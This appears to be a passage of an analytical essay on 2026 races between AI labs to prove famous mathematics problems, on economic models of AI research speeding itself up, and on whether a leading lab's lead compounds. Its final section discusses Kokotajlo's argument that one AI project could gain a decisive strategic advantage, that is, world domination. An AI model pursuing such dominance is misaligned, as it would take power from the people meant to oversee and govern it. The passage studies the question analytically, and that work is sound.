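Nobody can patent a theorem, so the AI companies that raced to solve famous mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026 were competing for credit and publicity. The best-documented race was over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians could not tell whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, an event they call blowup.

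In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems and offered $1 million for an answer. A proof of blowup in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force also counts as a solution under the official problem statement. Mathematicians often start with the Euler equations, where blowup should be easier to prove because they leave out viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out a fluid's motion.

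### The race for Navier–Stokes

Howlett (2026) reported in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* that people and AI were already racing to blow up these equations in June 2026. The latest results at that point seemed to favor the people.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem privately for about a year. They used Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and other models, without official backing from either employer. They built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced blowup using outside forces that were not smooth. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force on August 15. A week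 later they had verified a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and they began turning the AI's argument into a readable paper.

OpenAI started work on the Millennium problems on September 1, after its researchers heard rumors that somebody had solved two of them, according to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Since August 28, the company had been training a new model significantly more capable than its public model, GPT-6 Astra. It assigned groups of AI agents to every open Millennium problem and a few other problems. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can blow up.

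About 100 of the agents first solved an easier problem, blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and shared the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, proved blowup with a smooth outside force on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. The Lean version took another 17 hours. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026).

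On September 6 OpenAI offered Buckmaster and Alpöge a joint announcement that would recognize their priority, because it believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It then learned that they had solved the Euler problem with an outside force and did not yet have the Navier–Stokes result that OpenAI had raced to match.

The two sides published separately. Buckmaster announced the Euler result on the evening of September 7, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair had been first to get the result for the Euler equations with an outside force, and said it would not claim the Millennium Prize.

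### Who knew what

Both sides agree that OpenAI began work after hearing a rumor, which the company later connected to Buckmaster and Alpöge. They disagree about whether OpenAI received anything more than a rumor.

Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used an outside force. In a statement quoted in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, he wrote of that approach, "Almost nobody else I know of was working on it". He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked whether the drafts could have influenced OpenAI's model, but did not accuse the company of using them.

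OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It also says it investigated the pair's Codex prompts from the previous two months and found that those prompts could not have influenced the system. It does not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it considers this unlikely. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett reports that the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof."

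The outside force is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the official problem allows one and OpenAI had assigned some groups to that version. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. The European Mathematical Society (2026) described OpenAI's strategy as closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites. The agents could therefore have found the approach in published papers. It is harder to establish whether they did, because OpenAI had not released its full agent logs or the material behind its investigation when The Pioneer reported on the dispute on September 12.

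The two sides also disagree about their private talks. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. He also says that when he threatened to make the dispute public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck says he never tried to take away credit Alpöge had earned, and that the difficulty was how an Anthropic employee could be an author of OpenAI's separate proof. Bubeck apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career.

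### Entering a race on a rumor

OpenAI entered this race because it thought a rival had already finished, whereas in the preemption models a follower quits when it learns that a rival is ahead.

That could make sense for several reasons. A rumor that somebody has solved a problem suggests that it can be solved, which raises the expected return on trying. Trying was also fast, and cheap for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI did not need to come first to benefit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of the rumored result, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The company presented its proof as evidence of how quickly its models are improving, and a second proof would have served that purpose almost as well.

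But rumors can be badly wrong. Over Thanksgiving weekend in November, people speculated online that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the world's encryption. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts that Anthropic instead announced an attack that Monday on an encryption method that isn't widely used. The attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

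Mathematicians have had informal ways to limit this kind of entry. One who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a norm that senior professors do not solve a problem that someone else's doctoral student is known to be working on. If a company can respond to a rumor within days, researchers have more reason to hide their progress or to publish before they are ready. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results far earlier than they had planned. The survey of structural biologists found that scientists overestimated their chances of being scooped even before these events, so fear of such entry may change their behavior even if the entry itself stays rare.

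### What the prize is worth

On September 11, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, published a declaration criticizing how AI companies were competing. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 summarizes it in *陶哲軒等25名菲爾茲獎得主發聲明 批AI公司正摧毀數學*. The medallists objected that companies were treating famous problems as benchmarks for their models, and that teams were releasing solutions too quickly to draw out the new methods or credit earlier work properly. They argued that mathematicians value a hard problem mainly for the ideas people develop while solving it, and that those ideas may never become useful if nobody takes the time to absorb them.

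Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had used Navier–Stokes as an example eight days earlier, before either side announced anything. Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters already compute fluid flows well, so the answer itself would change little in practice. Tao valued the problem for the further advances that the search might produce, and worried that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil it as a source of those advances.

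This objection differs from the one economists make to patent races. In their models, racing wastes money but leads to the discovery sooner, and the discovery is worth the same however it is made. If Tao is right, racing can also make the discovery itself less valuable. A readable account written later could recover some of the lost value, if someone still wants to write it after the credit for the discovery has been awarded.

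Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign the letter and explained why in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). Others wanted tougher limits. After OpenAI released solutions to more problems on October 6, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) complained that the company had ignored its own advisers, who had recommended that AI companies not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models at all.

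### The second proof

On November 20, 73 days after OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof of blowup for Navier–Stokes without any outside force. This is a harder result, since the fluid has to reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it. On the same day, they and Matei Coiculescu released a human-readable proof for the Euler equations, also without a force. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both proofs used AI heavily.

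The second finishers added to the winner's work. They proved a stronger result on Navier–Stokes, and for Euler without a force, which OpenAI had reported solving in September, they supplied an argument that people can follow.

In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, the Clay Mathematics Institute announced no award for Navier–Stokes, and the million-dollar prize remains unclaimed. The institute said that the principles behind its rules still hold, and that they concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. A company that announces a proof first therefore has no automatic right to the money, whereas Bell's patent gave him a legal right he could enforce immediately.

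### Credit for the people who came before

A race can also deny credit to people who never entered it. In late October, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a consistent piece of mathematics. Physicists use this theory to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. According to 字母榜's *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the proof answers only half of another Millennium problem. OpenAI asked a committee of outside experts to check the proof and assess whether it properly credited earlier work.

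The committee reported on November 25 in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). It found that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. But the committee also found that the earlier work the construction rests on was "not properly credited".

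A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether it cites the right people. The priority rule doesn't help much either, because it ranks those who finish but doesn't settle how much credit they owe to the people whose earlier work they built on. AI may make this problem more common if it can complete a research program faster than the people who started it.

The committee withheld OpenAI's proof while checking it, which drew criticism, and then released all the remaining material. Anyone who finished a proof while OpenAI's was still confidential could plausibly claim to have worked independently, as teams can when they upload to the protein archive before a rival's structure becomes public. The committee has received several other submissions on Yang–Mills theory but has not yet published assessments of them.

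### Two proofs in one day

The closest finish came on November 23, when Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. The determinant adds certain products of the entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large tables, but Valiant conjectured that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent.

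Specialists call this the VP versus VNP problem, and many saw it as a step toward P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

OpenAI's proof of VP ≠ VNP appeared 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic's, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Anthropic's 70-page paper lists no human author. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that an internal research version of Claude produced the proof, the paper and the Lean code.

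Anthropic showed that for a table with n rows, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), where c is a positive constant. OpenAI's result has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but still enough to prove the conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). With its stronger result, Anthropic would have won a tournament as well as the race, but commentators gave the two companies nearly equal attention. Quanta called the results "dual proofs" in its headline.

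The two labs are unlikely to have made the discovery independently within four hours of each other. Suppose the second lab would have needed another month on average after the first succeeded, with the same chance of success in every hour. The chance of a gap this short would be about 0.5 percent. Even with an average wait of one week, it would be only 2 percent.

More likely, OpenAI already had a proof when Anthropic published. Its proof came with about 440,000 lines of Lean, and in September its system took 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof. Anthropic's release may have prompted OpenAI's. If so, little can be inferred from the gap between the announcements about when either lab made the discovery, or even which was first.

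### Whether a few labs win everything

These races could be a sign that AI is concentrating discovery in a few labs. In all three, OpenAI or Anthropic published first, using a model unavailable outside the company. This matches the earlier example in which AI multiplies only the strong lab's hazard rate.

Outsiders can still make major discoveries with public models. On the same day as the VP versus VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Aaronson calls this "a huge open problem for decades". The main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, a public model, and the three researchers checked and simplified the argument.

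| Problem | Gap between first and second | What the second party received | Did the winner use an unreleased model? | Could outsiders with public models compete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 73 days, between proofs of different strength | Credit for the harder result | Yes | Unclear, because Alpöge works at Anthropic |
| Yang–Mills existence | No second proof confirmed by November 25 | Nothing yet | Yes | No confirmed case |
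| VP versus VNP | 3 hours 47 minutes | Nearly equal attention | Yes | No confirmed case |
| Minimum spanning tree | No known second finisher | Not applicable | No | Yes, they won |

The Navier–Stokes case is hard to classify. Buckmaster and Alpöge used products that anyone can buy and had no official support, but The Pioneer does not specify which version of Claude they used, and Alpöge's employer has versions that it does not sell. They reached the Euler result before OpenAI had begun. An academic with a good research program and an AI subscription can evidently come close to leading a race, at least when working with somebody from an AI company.

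Outsiders may do best on problems that the labs ignore. OpenAI went straight for the Millennium problems, where a success would attract the most attention, but solving most other problems in mathematics would attract less. Outsiders can also pool their resources. Pace Nielsen, a mathematician who commented on Aaronson's post, pointed to a website where people contribute money and AI agents to a search for a proof that P and NP differ.

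### Whether coming first still means much

The same cases could also mean that AI makes near-ties common, so that being first is weaker evidence of who contributed what. If a rival publishes four hours later, the winner has made the result available only four hours sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI had also both recently disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

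A third group was also working on blowup in September. Within hours of Buckmaster's announcement, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar published a promising candidate for blowup in the Euler equations without an outside force, though not a full proof. Tao called the timing "sheer coincidence" and the result "completely independent". The group had used a neural network to find the candidate but otherwise used AI mainly for secondary tasks, so at least this coincidence had little to do with the new models.

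Other near-ties happen because the companies' work is connected. They choose problems from the same short list, train their models on much of the same published mathematics and react to news of each other. Two labs that follow the same published idea may finish together because the idea was ready to be used, in which case most of the credit belongs to whoever had the idea. OpenAI's offer of a joint release also shows that companies can choose to tie.

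A few labs could make most of the discoveries and still finish nearly tied, if they are closely matched and well ahead of everyone else. The VP versus VNP proofs fit this pattern, but the minimum spanning tree result does not. On present evidence, the labs have an advantage on the most famous problems, and the order in which they publish is a poor guide to how much each contributed.

### The attempts nobody hears about

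Famous cases can't show how often either pattern occurs, because they leave out failures and unreported attempts. Suppose two labs each try the same 100 problems and each solves a random ten. On average, they would have one solved problem in common and 18 that only one lab solved. If reporters wrote mainly about the problem both labs solved, near-ties would seem frequent.

A few failures are public. OpenAI tried all six Millennium problems that were then open, and in September announced a solution to only one. This was hardly a fair test of the other five, since OpenAI moved agents away from them after a few days. The Chinese science news site that carried 张's article also reported in an August headline that Anthropic had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge announced a proof in November. A count of failures made in August would therefore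 have given a different impression of what the company's models could do than one made in November.

Mathematicians who abandon a problem after hearing a rumor leave no record of doing so, just as firms that quit a patent race before filing do not appear in patent records. If such rumors often lead people to quit, published cases understate how much the labs' entry reduces competition.

A fixed set of problems gives a better record. First Proof Project's *Third Batch* (2026) tested five AI systems in October on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Each system had one try at each problem, and about 30 experts graded the answers for correctness, clarity and attribution without knowing which system had written them. The project published the failures as well as the successes. But the test covered only systems built on publicly available models and problems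 with proofs of at most 12 pages, so it can't measure how far ahead the labs' unreleased models are.

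## When AI research speeds itself up

In the mathematics races, AI companies used their models on problems that other people had set. They also use the models to build better models. If better models find better algorithms, and those algorithms produce better models, progress could speed up even with the same staff and chips. Whether it does depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Economists usually analyze this feedback loop for a single developer and leave out how it affects the gap between rivals.

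### A loop with a threshold

The usual starting point is a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the gain between 2019 and 2026 at a factor of 700, judged by the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model. With L researchers at work, A rises at a speed proportional to

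L^λ × A^φ

Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in one input. So φ is the percentage by which A's monthly gain increases when A is 1 percent higher.

A developer whose algorithms are 1 percent better has to add 1 percent more improvement each month to keep the same percentage growth. If φ is below 1, growth slows unless the developer keeps hiring, but if φ is above 1, growth speeds up even with its existing staff. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up while human labor, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.

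Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. With an elasticity of 0.8, the second takes 13.8 months, the third 15.8 and the tenth 42. With an elasticity of 1.2, the second takes 10.4 months, the third 9.1 and the tenth 3.4. Taken literally, an elasticity of 1.2 would produce infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, so the elasticity must fall at some point.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, φ is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. AI adds a second path from A back to itself. Better algorithms raise the model's capability, and a more capable model finds improvements faster. The strength of this path is the product of the two elasticities along it, and the total is

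φ + (effect of algorithms on capability) × (effect of capability on improvements)

Suppose φ is 0.4 and a 1 percent gain in algorithms raises capability by 2 percent. If a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up improvements by 0.2 percent, the total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is below 1, so progress slows. If it speeds them up by 0.4 percent, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates.

Automating research is therefore not enough to make it accelerate. In this model, AI could do all of the research and progress could still slow down, if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the AI's ability to find them. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

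### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent estimated

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out which side of the threshold AI companies are on. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ by one point on it.

They assumed that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, while the research effort behind them (people and computing power for experiments) also triples. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to keep itself going, those seven points have to triple the effective research effort, replacing the extra people and chips. That takes roughly 15 percent more research productivity per point. (Cunningham and colleagues work in logarithms; with ordinary compounding it is nearer 17 percent.)

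Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Staff at Anthropic later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, so the loop seems too weak to sustain an acceleration. At the threshold for sustaining one, research effort would have risen roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

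Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, which an average over 16 points would hide. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent rate would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold.

The inputs are also very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence on how much research effort a more capable model adds. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and if the true gain were twofold, the estimate would drop to about 4 percent. On the other hand, one published estimate they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that number lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster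 than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold.

I would not put much weight on this result, because one substitution can reverse it. The calibration is more useful for showing what AI companies would have to publish: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor, and how many of their technical advances come from AI.

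### If AI did all the research

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reaches a more dramatic conclusion, but about a later stage, when AI can do every research task.

In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months, and the doublings keep getting shorter. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

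Eth and Davidson summarize this as r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. They judged from past progress in several areas of computing that r is probably above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists earlier and later estimates, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Most of these estimates have ranges that include 1.

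The 2025 and 2026 papers disagree less than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues set the same return at exactly 1, so full automation would put their developer at the threshold. The developer falls short today because AI does only part of the work. By the 9 percent estimate, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises research effort by a little under half, while under full automation it would double research effort.

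Progress can also be fast without accelerating. Suppose software is doubling every month when AI takes over. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson think that gain is roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems in early 2025. If r is 3, the second doubling takes 19 days, the third takes 12, and the fourth takes less than 8.

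### Tasks that AI cannot do

Measuring research effort as a single number implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it means some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and L people do the rest, then even with unlimited efficiency, research output cannot exceed

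L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. When AI can do half the tasks and σ is 0, meaning that nothing makes up for anything else, output can at most double, because the people can only double their effort on the other half. With Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, it can rise about sixfold. Once efficiency has brought research close to that ceiling, making the AI cheaper to run achieves almost nothing until it learns to do more of the tasks.

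Capability gains alone also stall. If AI learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient, the developer has to spread the same computing power over more work. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs gains in both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both returns have to exceed 1.

Tadepalli estimated the return on capability from the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do. Tadepalli attributed just under half of this growth to software and the rest to more computing power, and still got a return of 3.45.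 The return on efficiency was only 1.07.

So efficiency alone cannot sustain an acceleration, yet it also seems more likely to fall short. It had the lower return in 80 percent of 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an acceleration, because the ranges only reflect how much the published estimates disagree. Estimates of efficiency progress, for example, run from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year.

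The capability result depends on the assumption that real AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as 96 tasks in a test suite. If more of the real work is long and hard to define, AI will take it over more slowly than Tadepalli estimates. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

### Experiments, judgment and data

Computing power for experiments may be the tightest constraint. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. If every idea needs a test of the same size, ten times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips will have ten times as many ideas but won't be able to run more tests. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need, and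 can shorten the time it takes to train each new model, which is now months. Attempts to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power have been inconclusive.

A week in August 2026 gives some idea of how scarce computing power is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that new security rules cut the chips allocated to experiments on its Astra models by 59 percent that week. Researchers moved other work onto about 85 percent of the freed chips.

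Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Tadepalli cites a reconstruction of progress between 2012 and 2023 that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency. Changes whose value depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. A developer whose computing power had stayed fixed would have missed most of that gain. But researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they kept getting larger computers. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for other kinds of methods.

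Human judgment is the second constraint. The parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and becomes instant, the engineer works twice as fast at most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this limit at the company, where people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research project. It found 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the researcher's choices. It preferred the suggestion of the best model from April 2026 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher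 had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. OpenAI's agents also still seem to need people. Over six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take someone four to eight hours.

Data could also run short. Some researchers argue that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better training data. A developer can filter out bad text only once, but AI may be able to help build the practice tasks that make up a growing part of training.

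AI may speed up some parts of model development much more than others. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven gains to cause growth spurts, which end when the part that improves more slowly makes up most of the cost. They also think AI may improve quickly at work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, but slowly at other work.

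### How much faster research has become

The largest estimates of the speedup come from counting activity or asking staff. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what the figure implies about researchers' speed. If everything other than coding were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could not have raised code output nearly that much. Some of the extra code may therefore come from work that nobody would have bothered with before, such as building small tools and fixing old bugs.

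The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 survey in which 130 Anthropic research staff compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Such surveys are hard to rely on. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier one, which Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 risk report, and judged that it provided little evidence about risk. Its reasons were the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

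Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would not show how fast AI is progressing, since computing power and training time also matter. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about fortyfold.

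METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far to measure results instead. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

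| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level | Quantity of code |
| Staff survey, Anthropic | 4 times | People's estimates of their own output |
| AI agents' working time, OpenAI | 3.1 workdays per human workday | Hours, whether or not the work was useful |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Growth in models' test scores |

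METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzes the scores, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Using figures from the private version of the same report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97.

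AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI, which publishes the capabilities index, found that the top score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, before AI agents did much research. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason through a problem before answering. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the more recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this speed-up, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

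The pace of progress can double even when the loop is below the threshold, because Anthropic keeps adding staff and chips. Suppose algorithms improve by 1 percent for each 1 percent of extra research effort, and each 1 percent improvement adds half a percent to that effort through better AI. Algorithms would then eventually improve twice as fast as they would from the added staff and chips alone. If the company stopped hiring and buying chips, progress would gradually slow down.

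## Models of a leader and a follower in automated AI research

Many people expect that once AI does AI research, the leading developer will pull away for good. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought in which any gap in AI capabilities could only grow once AI does AI research.

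A compounding lead is one that grows because being ahead speeds up the leader's progress. Faster research alone doesn't produce a compounding lead, at least if we measure the lead in time.

### Two labs on the same path

Suppose two AI labs follow the same path, with one three months ahead. If capability grows tenfold a year, the leader is 1.8 times as capable as the follower (10 to the power of one quarter). If both labs then automate their research and capability grows a hundredfold a year, the leader becomes 3.2 times as capable as the follower, though it is still three months ahead.

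A time lead grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress. If the leader gets from one level to the next in six months and the follower needs nine, a three-month lead becomes a six-month lead. The follower might be slower because it has fewer chips. It could also be faster than the leader was, because by then chips are cheaper and other people have published more research.

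So far each lab has made all its own discoveries. Now suppose that some new ideas come from public research and reach both labs at once. Assume that a lab's capability and the rate of its own discoveries are both proportional to the number of ideas it has, and that the leader's stock of ideas grows tenfold in a year. The table shows how an initial three-month lead changes over that year.

| Share of the leader's new ideas that come from public research | Time lead after a year | Capability lead after a year (ratio) | Growth in the capability lead (difference) |
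|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 1.8 | 10 times |
| Half | 24 days | 1.16 | 3.2 times |
| 90 percent | 9 days | 1.06 | 1.3 times |

In every row, the leader has more extra ideas at the end of the year than at the start. But ideas now arrive ten times as fast, so the follower needs much less time to make up any given number of them.

### Two cars on a ramp

Confusing these measures undermined an argument that a modest lead in AI could let one project take over the world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that AI would transform the world gradually, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even under that assumption, Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project could dominate the world at 30 percent or more.

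Kokotajlo argued from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If history runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years should be enough.

Kokotajlo then described how a project might build up such a lead. Each project can use all the public ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas and discovers new ones fastest, so its lead over the second project grows. It doesn't have to out-invent the rest of the world combined, as skeptics had said it would.

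A few months later Kokotajlo noticed the mistake and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage, the ability to achieve world domination). The gap that grows in the model is a number of secret ideas, but the military argument depends on a lead in time. If two identical cars speed up on a highway ramp, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays the same. If 90 percent of the push comes from a wind that blows on both cars equally, the distance grows only a little and the gap in time shrinks a lot, as in the last row of the table.

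A project that makes only a small part of the world's progress would therefore struggle to keep a long lead. Kokotajlo reckons that keeping a three-year lead while everything speeds up would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo kept the original claims that a lead of four months to three years would probably be decisive and that leads of this size are reasonably common in technology, but dropped the claim that the leader would have a good chance of keeping such a lead for several years. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start would probably have enough of an advantage. The simple model above doesn't support this if the other 70 percent is public, because a three-month lead would then shrink to about two weeks within a year. A company in that position would need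 some other advantage, or rivals that kept their work secret from each other.

A reader of the review asked whether power depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that a better model would probably work that way. The distinction matters because, if power comes from the capability lead, two labs that share nothing can stay three months apart while the leader becomes increasingly dominant.

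### Knowledge that leaks from the leader

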